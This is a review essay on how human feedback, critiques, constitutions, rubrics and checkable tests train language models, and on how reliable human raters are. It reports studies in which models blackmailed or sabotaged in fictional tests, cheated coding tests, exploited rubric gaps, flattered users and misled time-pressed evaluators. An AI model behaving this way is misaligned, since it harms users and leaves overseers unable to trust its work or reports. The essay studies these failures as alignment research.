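On the standard Elo scale, a lead of 169 points over ordinary choices means winning about 73% of the time. The evidence is limited to 263 comparisons on 40 prompts, and the 95% confidence interval for the lead runs from 4 to 247 points, or a win rate of 51% to 81%. The evaluators chose between answers, the format that favoured rankings in Bansal and colleagues' experiment, so the type of test is unlikely to explain why ordinary choices lost.

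The methods in the last four rows still train the model on comparisons. The highlights changed which answers the model compared, giving it pairs in which one answer fixed a known fault in the other. CH-Wang and colleagues did not test a model that criticised and rewrote its own answers without human help, so some of the benefit may come from the rewriting itself. The methods that used rewrites also started from a model that had already learned to imitate the rewritten answers. That model was no better than the original, so this head start alone probably doesn't explain the gap.

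### Written critiques

Written critiques can explain a fault as well as locate it. In 2022, Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues had a model improve its answers using written feedback, then trained it on the improved versions. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) instead used critiques to train the reward model. In one experiment, Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, learned to write short stories, and in the other, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 learned to plan experiments in AI alignment research. A stronger Claude model stood in for the human expert, writing a long assessment of each output and scoring it.

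The reward model started as a copy of the small model. Every few hundred training steps, Ye and Benton collected assessments of the policy's latest outputs and updated the reward model. They measured success as the share of the possible improvement the policy achieved, where 100% means doing as well as a policy trained directly on the expert's scores.

The story-writing policy reached 100% when its reward model learned from full assessments. When the reward model learned from the same amount of data but only from the scores, the policy overoptimised within 200 steps of every update, meaning that its reward-model score rose while the true quality of its work fell. Both reward models received regular updates on the policy's latest outputs, so old data cannot explain the difference.

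That is good evidence for the signal explanation, but some of the benefit may come from reasoning and not from the extra information in the feedback. The reward model trained on assessments also learned to write out its reasoning before giving a score, while the other gave a score straight away.

Reward models trained on the critiques alone did as well as those also trained on the expert's scores, and both brought the policy to about 80% of the possible improvement. This took 3,000 critiques at the start and 1,500 more at each update. A critique can describe how good a story is, so it can supply some of the information a comparison leaves out about how much better one story is than another.

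Collecting critiques on this scale from people would be expensive. At ten minutes per story, the first 3,000 critiques would take 500 hours. Ye and Benton also tried putting a few of the expert's assessments, or a marking guide drawn from them, into the reward model's prompt. This achieved at most about 35% of the possible improvement. For Haiku, it was no better than the reward model with no expert feedback, which achieved 39%. They ran each method only once or twice, and a human expert might be less consistent than a model.

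### Teaching a model to judge arguments

*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) contains human experts' judgements of arguments in subjects such as ethics, decision theory and AI safety, where there is often no way to check an answer. Each item pairs a short position with a critique of it. Experts score the critique from 0 to 1 on several qualities, including how central its target is to the position and how successfully it attacks that target, and then give an overall score. Rating a short item takes 5 to 15 minutes. Cooper and colleagues reason that people who disagree about free will can still often agree on whether an objection is good.

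One position in the dataset is an argument meant to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and therefore Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". The experts scored it between 0 and 0.05, since a report of what someone believes is still a plain fact. A similarly worded critique places the hidden moral claim in the second premise, which implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do. The experts scored this critique between 0.95 and 1. Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, gave the first critique 0.9.

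*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes an attempt to teach this kind of discrimination to Qwen 3.6-27B, a mid-sized open model. The researchers trained it to predict the expert's score as a single digit. They divided the data in five different ways, each time training on roughly 340 rated critiques and testing on critiques the model had not seen. Training closed about half of the gap between the original model and Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger judge.

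The researchers measured how often the model ranked two critiques in the wrong order, giving more weight to mistakes on pairs the experts had scored far apart. On one split of the data, this error was 0.111 before training, 0.076 after three passes through the ratings and 0.053 after twelve. The main results come from three passes, so they probably understate how much the model can learn from the ratings.

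Most of the improvement came from recognising bad critiques. In one test set, the original model gave a score of 0.9 or more to 29% of the worthless critiques written by AI models and 10% of the worthless ones written by people. After training, it gave none of them such a high score. The model could have merely learned to distrust an AI writing style. Cooper and colleagues warn that style alone could produce good results on their dataset. For example, they wrote many of the longer critiques themselves, and nearly all of those are strong. The trained model kept its advantage when they had the critiques reworded, so the advantage doesn't depend on exact wording, but it could still depend on features that survive rewording, such as the amount of detail.

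A few hundred ratings, most of them from one person, Emery Cooper, are unlikely to have taught the model much philosophy. The researchers think the ratings brought out abilities that the model already had but was not using. That would still count as transmitting judgement, though the model may have learned an expert's standards more than her skill.

Models can still learn more from the experts' ratings. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger version of the dataset, with 1,461 critiques. The research group Epoch AI explains that a model's score is the correlation between its ratings and the experts' average ratings, multiplied by 100. Because the experts' ratings are noisy, a perfect judge would score only about 85. The best models tested by August 2026 scored well below that.

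But the experiment covers only the first half of RLHF. Nobody has yet reported training a policy against this judge, and its developers expect that a policy would exploit its weaknesses. There is reason for caution, because Metz and colleagues found that accurate reward models sometimes trained poor agents. The judge's developers also did not train a second judge on comparisons, so it is unclear whether scores were a better signal than comparisons would have been.

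### Is it easier to learn what is wrong?

Much of the useful feedback in these experiments was negative. CH-Wang and colleagues' annotators marked nine passages they disliked for every one they liked, and the model rewrote only the disliked ones. The judge of arguments improved mostly by rejecting bad critiques. These results fit Cheng's (2026) argument in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* that people can teach a model "what is wrong" more reliably than "which is better".

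According to Cheng, which answer is better depends on who is asking, what they already know, and how accuracy, tone and detail trade off. A rater has to compress all of this into one choice, and the model may learn something simpler that tends to go with approval, such as agreeing with the user. Errors, by contrast, are supposed to be separate and checkable. For example, it is wrong to call Paris the capital of Germany, whoever is asking. Prohibiting an error also rules out some answers permanently, so with enough prohibitions any remaining answer should be acceptable.

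Cheng presents no new experiments but cites several methods that rely on negative feedback. One penalises a model's wrong solutions to mathematics problems without rewarding its correct ones, and matches standard reinforcement learning on two mathematics benchmarks. Cheng argues that this works because a pretrained model already gives some probability to good answers, so making bad answers less likely makes good ones more likely.

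This result doesn't show that people convey more when they point out faults. In mathematics, the same check marks solutions right or wrong, so both kinds of training start from the same information and differ in how they use it. Some of Cheng's other examples are not purely negative either. Kahneman–Tversky optimisation learns from answers labelled desirable as well as undesirable, and Constitutional AI uses a model to generate preference data from written principles.

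A model that refuses every request never states a falsehood or gives dangerous instructions, which is also a problem for the claim that prohibitions eventually leave only good answers. To rule out useless refusals, the developer has to decide which answers are helpful, and that depends on context, just as Cheng says preferences do. Many prohibitions also have exceptions. For example, a model shouldn't reveal private data unless the user is asking for her own records. Cheng accepts that helpfulness, creativity and tone may need positive feedback, and recommends negative feedback mainly for safety, factual accuracy and consistency.

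People do not always agree about faults, either. CH-Wang and colleagues' annotators agreed moderately about which answer was better (0.47 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but hardly at all about which passages to mark. The researchers note that annotators did not have to mark every fault, so they might have agreed with marks they did not make. Even so, the faults do not seem to form a short list that anyone could check. Both critiques of the Aunt Dahlia argument pointed out a fault, but telling the good critique from the bad one took expertise.

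A fairer test would be to have the same people spend equal time marking only faults and marking only strengths, then train a separate model on each set. None of these experiments did that.

### How much of the shortfall did a new signal remove?

The largest measured gain comes from Ye and Benton's story-writing experiment. The policy achieved 8% of the possible improvement when the reward model had no expert feedback, and between 80% and 100% when it had critiques. Expert ratings closed about half of the gap between the judge of arguments and a stronger model. In Metz and colleagues' simulations, the best signal removed the whole shortfall in some environments and left a large one in others. CH-Wang and colleagues found a clear improvement over ordinary choices, but they had no measure of the best possible result, so the fraction of the shortfall removed is unknown.

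Ye and Benton set their 100% mark by training the policy on the expert's scores alone, with the expert available to score every new story, which took on the order of 100,000 scores. Scores alone were enough in that setup, but they failed when a reward model had to learn from a limited number of them and then score new stories by itself. Critiques made that reward model much harder to exploit and reduced the number of expert judgements needed by a factor of 3 to 20. The experiment did not include comparisons, so it does not show whether they would have worked as well as scores if the expert had judged every story.

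## What changes when written principles or checkable results replace ratings?

Even with written critiques, an expert has to read thousands of a model's outputs. Developers can avoid most of that reading if people write a standard once and a model or program applies it to every answer. The standard might be a list of principles, a checklist for a particular prompt, or a test a computer can run. Human judgement then enters mainly when people write the standard, and training can lose whatever they don't manage to put into words.

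### Grading by written principles

In 2022 Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, which uses a short list of principles in two stages. In the first, a model answers prompts that invite harmful replies, criticises each answer using one of the principles, rewrites it, and learns to imitate the rewritten version. In the second, the model writes pairs of answers, and an AI judge picks the answer in each pair that better fits a principle. Bai and colleagues trained a reward model on these choices and on human comparisons of helpfulness, then used it to train the model by reinforcement learning, as in ordinary RLHF.

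Human evaluators found that models trained on comparisons made by an AI judge with written principles were less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than models trained on human comparisons about harm. This suggests that such a judge can replace the people who make the comparisons. It isn't evidence against comparisons as a format, because the reward model still learned from them. The principles contained only a few sentences of human judgement about harm, so the judge relied on what it had already learned from human writing to apply them to thousands of cases.

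Deliberative alignment, which Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI described in 2024, trains a model to reason from a written policy:

1. The model receives a prompt together with the relevant policy, and works out how the policy applies before it answers.
2. A second model, which can also see the policy, grades the answers, and the developer keeps the good ones.
3. The developer removes the policy from the prompts and trains the model on the reasoning and the answers, so that it learns to recall the policy unaided.
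4. During reinforcement learning, the grading model scores new answers against the policy.

OpenAI reported that its o1 model, trained this way, resisted more jailbreaks than the older GPT-4o and refused fewer harmless requests. But o1, unlike GPT-4o, also reasoned at length before answering, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the policy. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls deliberative alignment helpful but "not a complete solution", because a model can give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations.

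Written policies also leave cases undecided. Anthropic researchers generated more than 300,000 queries that forced models from four developers to trade one value against another. They found thousands of cases where the developers' written specifications contradicted themselves or allowed more than one reading. A human rater would at least have picked an answer in these cases, while a model grading by the specification has to rely on whatever else it has learned.

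OpenAI fills some of the gaps with examples. Its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, pairs good and bad answers to difficult prompts. If a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, the good answer provides one and the bad answer first raises ethical questions. The pair resembles an RLHF comparison, but it comes with the principle that makes one answer better. OpenAI still doubts that explicit rules will ever cover everything that matters, such as expressing uncertainty well and avoiding bad surprises.

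### Two documents from 2026

Anthropic published its first constitution for Claude in May 2023, as a set of instructions. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI 'constitution' for Claude* (2026), Claude struggled to apply them to situations they didn't cover. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which applies to the company's general-access models, gives reasons for the behaviour Anthropic wants. For example, Anthropic wants Claude to put safety first when its aims conflict, and so not undermine appropriate human oversight, because current models may be mistaken or have flawed values. A few absolute rules remain, such as a ban on helping to make biological weapons. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reports that Anthropic uses the document in training to produce synthetic data and rank responses.

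OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes the purpose as giving models "good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address". In a passage that bears directly on flattery, the new Spec warns that a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" will fail in cases its users did not anticipate, but that a model that privately decides what people really want would undermine their agency. GPT may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email, but the user decides whether to send it.

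In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the change smaller than it looks. He regards the five values as rules of action, whereas Anthropic's constitution emphasises character. He also objects that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do when the values conflict. That is a serious weakness in a document meant to convey judgement, since people mostly need judgement in hard cases.

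OpenAI keeps explicit rules partly because, without them, the public could not tell whether a behaviour was a mistake or a choice. It also argues that greater intelligence won't settle how to trade one value against another, because people disagree about such trade-offs. But neither document is evidence that the models have absorbed its contents. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec.

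### Do reasons generalise better than rules or examples?

The best evidence that they do comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional scenarios where it could pursue its goal by blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. The model took the harmful action 22% of the time on average. They then trained copies of the model on different sets of examples.

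| Training data | Size | Took the bait |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI declining similar bait | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar examples with more explicit ethical reasoning | 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| A larger set with ethical reasoning | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

(A token is a word or part of a word.) All the examples in the second and third rows showed the right action, so the action alone taught the model fairly little. Kutasov and colleagues tried selecting examples with the preference model they used for RLHF, but this worked even less well than the 15% version. They suspect that the preference model was bad at evaluating such situations.

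The advice data didn't resemble the test, since the user faced the dilemma and Claude only gave advice. Yet 3 million tokens of it worked as well as 85 million tokens of scenarios similar to the test. The resulting model also had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour in a broader automated assessment. In the last step of producing the data, Claude rewrote each response with the relevant section of the constitution in view. When the researchers skipped that step, the model misbehaved on the test 19% of the time.

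These comparisons don't isolate the effect of reasons. The researchers got the examples with more ethical reasoning by giving Claude extra instructions, the best of which told it to be transparent and to leave final decisions to humans. The answers therefore contained clearer principles as well as more explanation. Similarly, the rewriting step could have improved the advice as well as the reasons for it.

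Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, isolated the effect of the reasons more directly. They wrote three constitutions with the same five rules, including avoiding harm, being honest and never gaming an evaluation. One gave no reasons. Another told the model to follow the rules because its constitution assigned them. The third derived the other rules from a rule to favour America. For instance, the model should avoid harm because America's lead in AI depends on the world trusting American AI. They trained a separate copy of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on each constitution.

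The models did learn the reasons. When asked to explain a choice, the second model cited its constitution and the third cited benefits to America. But the three differed little on tests of honesty and harmful behaviour. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward each model for answering harmful requests disguised as mathematics problems, and all three became about equally harmful. Before most of their harmful answers, the models reasoned that their rules did not apply, whichever constitution they had learned.

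The two studies may conflict less than they seem to. Khursheed and colleagues taught all three constitutions partly through answers that reasoned about how the rules applied, so even the model with bare rules was trained on examples of applying them to particular cases. In Kutasov and colleagues' experiment, working through cases may have mattered more than justifying each rule. American interests are also a strange reason for avoiding harm, and a model might generalise better from the ordinary reason that harm is bad for the people who suffer it. Finally, Khursheed and colleagues trained only one model on each constitution, so they could have missed a modest difference.

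Kutasov and colleagues also found that a model can know its principles without fully adopting them. After training on documents about the constitution, models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think. The difference persisted in Claude Opus 4.5, a finished product.

### Scoring with rubrics

A general principle such as "be helpful" gives a grader little to go on. A rubric breaks the standard for one prompt into separate criteria, often written by an expert or by a model working from an expert's answer. A grading model marks each criterion as met or not. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a typical formula for the reward,

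R = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

where each s is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if not, and each w is the criterion's weight. Suppose the prompt asks why bread rises, for a child. The rubric might give 5 points for explaining that yeast makes gas, 3 for saying that the gas stretches the dough, and 2 for using words a child would know. An answer that meets the first two criteria but uses the word "fermentation" scores 0.8.

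The weights record how much each fault matters, which a comparison does not. But the formula divides by the total weight, so a perfect limerick and a perfect medical answer still count equally. A developer could fix this by weighting some prompts more heavily, but someone would have to decide how much more.

Rubrics also omit things. If an answer about bread meets all three criteria and then adds that eating raw dough is good for you, it still scores 1. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured the effect of such omissions on a model trained to answer medical questions. The judges, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts when they applied the rubrics. Without the rubrics, they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% of prompts.

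The grading was strong in both cases, so most of this reversal probably comes from the rubrics rather than careless marking. The judges without rubrics were AI models, not doctors, and they may have undervalued real medical improvements. Even so, this result weakens the case for replacing comparisons with written criteria, because comparisons made without such criteria revealed the problem here.

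Grading models also make mistakes. To measure these, *Rubric Dropout* compares the judge used in training with a stronger judge from a different family of models. Both mark the policy's answers to unfamiliar prompts every 20 training steps. If the training judge accepts more and more criteria that the stronger judge rejects, the policy is probably learning to exploit the training judge's mistakes. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted biases in the grading model, which let them identify when the policy began to exploit each one.

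*Rubric Dropout* proposes leaving out a random selection of criteria at each training step, so that the rubric keeps changing. This makes it harder for the policy to tailor its answers to particular criteria, but it does not add criteria that were missing from the original rubric. *RubricArmor* (2026) aims to repair defective rubrics before training starts, and developers could combine the two methods. Repair seems the better answer to the medical result, though it depends on someone noticing what the rubric lacks before a policy exploits the gap.

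### Results a program can check

For some tasks, a program can check whether an answer is right. It can compare the policy's final answer to a mathematics problem with the known one, or run a set of tests on code the policy has written. The reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) treats this as a rubric with a single criterion. People choose the problems and write the answer keys and tests, but no one has to rate the policy's answers.

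Such a check doesn't favour answers that merely look good. It rewards backtracking, which comparisons discouraged in Zhao and colleagues' example, whenever it leads to more correct solutions. Consistent with this, OpenAI used to instruct models in its Model Spec to show their work before answering problems that required calculation, but says that newer models learn to do so through reinforcement learning. A program's result also provides outside information of the kind that can lower Rodriguez Dominguez's error floor.

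A correct final answer can follow from bad reasoning, and a reward of 0 or 1 based only on the answer doesn't reveal that. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, describes work that uses rubrics to penalise spurious steps in mathematics. It also reports a study in which combining checkable rewards for problems with definite answers and rubrics for open-ended questions worked better than using either alone, probably because each covers tasks that the other handles badly.

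Tests can be exploited too. Khursheed and colleagues trained gpt-oss-20b on coding tasks whose tests it could cheat. This raised its cheating rate from 3% to 38% on new tasks that a model could pass only by cheating, because their tests contradicted the instructions. The models that had learned a constitution with a rule against gaming evaluations also learned to cheat. Rewarding them during the same training for following the constitution in ordinary conversation did not reduce their cheating on these tasks.

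All the training tasks were open to cheating, so 38% is not an estimate of what happens when developers train on tests they have tried to make secure. On other tasks, which involved single written answers and no coding environment, the models with a constitution still cheated about half as often as the one without. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat when training rewards cheating. They describe explanations as an addition to well-designed rewards, not a substitute.

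### A new signal in mostly static training

All these methods change the signal but leave much of the training process alone. The principles, rubrics or tests usually stay the same throughout a training run, each attempt ends without lasting consequences, and the model's weights stop changing at release. Kutasov and colleagues got a large improvement in unfamiliar situations by changing what the training examples contained, without continual updating or lasting consequences. This is good evidence for the signal explanation.

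Programs that check results also remove one part of static training. They score the current policy's own answers, so they need neither a learned reward model nor old ratings that can go out of date. But scoring current answers doesn't help if the test itself rewards the wrong thing, and Khursheed and colleagues' models still learned to cheat.

The medical result is harder to assign. It fits the signal explanation because the rubrics lacked information about what made an answer good. It also fits the structure explanation because a person who saw the policy's answers getting worse could have added the missing criteria if the training had allowed it. To separate the two, a developer could give experts the same number of hours to write rubrics in each of two training runs. In one run, they would spend all those hours before training began. In the other, they would save half for revising the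 rubrics in response to the policy's answers. If the second policy turned out much better, the problem would be the fixed standard.

Spizzirri objects to fixed written principles too, but developers revise their documents. Anthropic replaced its 2023 constitution, and OpenAI has changed its Model Spec repeatedly since 2024, partly in response to public criticism. OpenAI usually aims to describe behaviour no more than three months ahead of what its models currently do. The standard therefore changes over several models, but it often stays fixed within a single training run, when a policy can try thousands of times to exploit a gap in the document before anyone rewrites it.

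## Are the judgements people give stable and accurate enough to learn from?

Ratings, critiques and written principles all come from somebody's judgement. If that judgement is unstable or mistaken, a richer signal conveys the mistake in more detail, and new data contains more mistakes of the same kind.

Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2026), in *AI alignment is a human problem*, a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, list five bottlenecks in human supervision:

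- People's judgements are biased and depend on context.
- Their values differ and conflict.
- They have limited attention and can get through only so much material.
- They find it hard to reason about what would have happened otherwise.
- They cannot verify work that is beyond their expertise.

Developers could pay for more attention and expertise, but paying more would not resolve conflicts between raters' values. Ratings that differ because of those conflicts may all be sound.

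### What makes a rating accurate?

The answer depends on why the developer asked for the rating. Coyne's three roles for raters imply different standards, and the evidence role has two parts.

| Role of the rater | An accurate rating | Who should rate | What disagreement suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgement | Matches what the designers would have chosen | People who reliably agree with the designers | Someone has misread the designers |
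| Giving evidence about a fact | Matches the fact | People with relevant knowledge | Someone is wrong |
| Giving evidence about a community's views | Reflects what the community thinks | A representative group, or people who know the community well | The community is divided |
| Deciding with authority | Has no outside standard to match, so what matters is a fair process | A random, representative group | People want different things, and a fair procedure has to settle it |

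Developers often check raters by measuring how much they agree with one another, or by comparing their ratings with answers the developers chose. These checks suit raters who stand in for the designers, but not raters who represent the public, because a developer who removes raters who disagree also removes views it set out to collect.

OpenAI's InstructGPT team favoured contractors who agreed with its researchers at least 75% of the time, which fits the role of applying the researchers' own standards. Anthropic's 2022 team mostly let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves, and hoped for the wisdom of the crowd. Instructions rarely tell raters which role they have. OpenAI asked its contractors to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without saying whose idea of harm to apply. Coyne suspects that such vagueness partly explains why raters often disagree.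 If so, two raters who disagree may both be accurate by different standards, and clearer instructions would be an easy remedy.

### Preferences made on the spot

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people who answered the same political question twice, months apart, often gave almost unrelated answers. Many seemed to answer without having an opinion. Psychologists later argued that even people who care about a question often construct a preference when asked, using whatever considerations come to mind. For example, people may choose one option over another but rate the second higher. They also respond differently to a "90% survival rate" and a "10% mortality rate", although the two mean the same thing.

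Ghafouri and colleagues looked for similar behaviour in two public datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, in which people gave scores from 0 to 100. They found pairs of very similar items scored by the same person, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent, but the median annotator was inconsistent on 56% of their own pairs. This difference is possible only if the less consistent annotators contributed relatively few pairs, so the 56% is probably based on only a few scores per person.

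In 44 of the inconsistent PRISM pairs, the prompt and the answer were identical both times. The researchers sorted these by likely cause:

- In 25 cases, the annotator seemed to have no real preference. One person scored the same exchange, a "Hello" and a polite offer of help, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.
- In 14, the annotator seemed to have constructed a preference. One person gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which could seem either balanced or evasive.
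- In four, the annotator had probably misread the task. One gave 47 and then 1 to an answer that merely repeated the prompt.
- In one, the annotator seemed to hold a real but unsettled view.

These are proportions of the inconsistencies, not of all ratings. The greeting is the least worrying case, since random scores for greetings have little effect on what a reward model learns about anything else. The reply about Kanye West matters more, because developers rely on raters most when a question has no obvious answer. Both datasets use scores, whereas RLHF mostly uses comparisons. Someone who can't decide whether a greeting deserves 50 or 100 may still reliably prefer it to an insult.

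PluriHarms asks people how harmful a prompt is. On three pairs of prompts that differed only in wording, 17% of the paired scores differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version about maximising power output by changing boron levels. Ghafouri and colleagues treat this as a constructed preference, but someone who knew little about reactors could easily have missed the danger in the second request. In that case, the annotator had a stable view about sabotage but lacked the expertise to apply it.

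Asking raters the same question more than once can't show whether they understand it the same way. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, each may answer consistently, and their disagreement will look like a difference in values.

### Does the noise average out?

A large dataset can average out raters' individual mistakes, but not a bias they share. The Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, shows that a majority verdict can be more accurate than the individual judgements behind it. If 11 raters judge independently and each is right 70% of the time, their majority verdict is right 92% of the time. But if a shared bias makes each of them right only 40% of the time on some kind of prompt, adding raters makes the verdict worse. The majority verdict of 11 raters is then right 25% of the time, and that of 101 raters only about 2% of the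 time.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that some of the inconsistency they found is the harmful kind. In PluriHarms, the less consistent annotators rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on average than the more consistent ones. Random errors around a common view would not produce such a one-sided difference. Leaving out the least consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

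The scale itself might make some annotators look consistent, since one who scores most prompts close to 100 has little room to vary. When an annotator changes a verdict, the new one is not necessarily better. The researchers say it is still unknown whether filtering or reweighting annotators by consistency would improve a reward model.

Flattery is a better-documented candidate for a shared bias. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) examined which features of an answer predicted raters' choices in Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons. Agreement with the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the best predictors. Raters also favoured truthful answers, all else being equal.

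Agreeing with a user who is right isn't flattery, so Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) separated users' valid claims from invalid ones in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They used an AI grader to judge whether the claims were valid and to score how much each answer agreed with them. The gaps below are the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable answer, minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

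| Dataset | Gap overall | On valid factual claims | On invalid claims about morality or relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 points | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

People preferred agreement mostly when it was appropriate. The large exception is Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers to their own prompts. HH-RLHF used paid workers who imagined themselves as the user, and Community Alignment recruited annotators in five countries to study differences in values. People may be more forgiving of flattery when they are the ones being flattered, but the datasets also differ in their prompts and answers, so this comparison can't show whether that explains the exception.

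Training can turn raters' mild preference for agreement into a strong tendency in the model. When two answers in HH-RLHF differed in agreeableness, people preferred the more agreeable one 59% of the time. If a reward model learned this preference exactly and nothing else separated the two answers, the optimal policy under a weak KL penalty (β = 0.1) would choose the more agreeable one about 97% of the time. Flattery would then come partly from how training uses the feedback, even though the bias began with the raters.

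Replacing human raters with AI judges doesn't necessarily remove the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also trained a small Llama model with AI judges whose rubrics emphasised values such as supportiveness and empathy. The model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than models trained with rubrics that played those values down. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect. In a separate test of 14 models, without further training, putting a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points.

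### When raters cannot check the answer

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training makes a model's mistakes harder to spot. They trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, then paid people to judge the results. Evaluators had three minutes per question, with the passage available, and ten minutes per program.

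After RLHF, evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the models' outputs, but the models were hardly more correct. Evaluators accepted 65% to 70% of wrong answers to questions about passages, up from 41% to 47% before training, and 48% of wrong programs, up from 30%. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their programs were harder to read, yet often passed the few simple tests that evaluators wrote.

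Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems with this training. The code cut the passages so short that the policy could not answer 86% to 88% of the questions, and the reward model didn't see the passages at all. When the policy can't find the right answer and the reward model can't recognise it, the policy can improve its score only by sounding better. When they used a newer base model, allowed room to reason and gave both models the full passage, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training.

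They reran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human evaluations. Another version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from Wen's team. The team says it withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who lack time to check a long document, and that many developers also have to shorten their inputs.

That defence works better for the reward model than for the policy. In realistic hard tasks, the policy may well have more information than its judge, whereas here neither had the information it needed. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll restored the passage to both, so their experiment doesn't show what a well-informed policy learns from a poorly informed judge. The human evaluations remain good evidence that people under time pressure accept many wrong answers from a persuasive model, but they are much weaker evidence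 that ordinary RLHF teaches models to be persuasive in this way.

More time would probably have helped the evaluators. The correct answers about the passages came from groups of three to five people with no time limit, so the task was within human ability.

In a larger study, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people recruited online. The raters did tasks related to AI safety, such as spotting deception, unsafe plans and false claims. The most popular answer among three raters was correct 62.5% of the time, compared with 65.3% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. On 12.7% of all the questions, the raters were right and Claude was wrong, so the raters' judgements contained information that the model's lacked. The researchers chose tasks that were difficult for AI models, so neither score describes ordinary chatbot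 feedback.

AI help tended to hide that knowledge. In one method, Claude offered three possible answers with reasons. In the other, Google's Gemini split the task into parts and filled in the ones it was confident about.

| Type of help | Raters correct when the model was wrong: unaided | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Three possible answers from Claude | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Task divided up by Gemini | 36.2% | 21.8% |

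Overall accuracy barely changed, because raters with help did better on questions the model got right. But their mistakes were more like the model's, and a majority vote cannot correct mistakes that everyone shares. The comparison between conditions was observational, so it doesn't prove that the help caused the change. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that existing proposals for AI-assisted supervision, such as having models debate each other, have no good way of combining evidence with correlated errors, and these results are an example of that difficulty.

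### Training raters and correcting their mistakes

Developers can also try to change how people answer. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) studied this with a simple driving game. A vehicle loses a point for each move, gains one for a coin and gains 50 for reaching its goal. If one short path picks up a coin and another heads straight for the goal without reaching it, a rater could prefer the first because it earned more points, or the second because it showed better decisions. An algorithm that learns from the choice has to assume one of these standards, and will misinterpret the choice if the rater used the other.

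The researchers taught everyone the same scoring rules, then tried three ways of steering raters towards one standard:

- Displaying each path's points, or how far its decisions fell short of the best ones, strongly shifted choices towards the matching standard. Developers could not normally do this, because they would need to know the true reward already.
- Training people to work out one of these numbers also had a strong effect. When people then moved to a different game, the training carried over for points but not for the quality of decisions, which they found more tiring to calculate.
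- Changing only the question had a small effect. Asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" shifted choices towards points, but asking which reflected "better decision-making" made no significant difference.

The algorithm usually learned a better reward function when people's choices fitted the assumed standard more closely. But it learned a worse one from people trained to count points in the original game than from people with no such training. The experiments on training and wording had only nine or ten people in each group.

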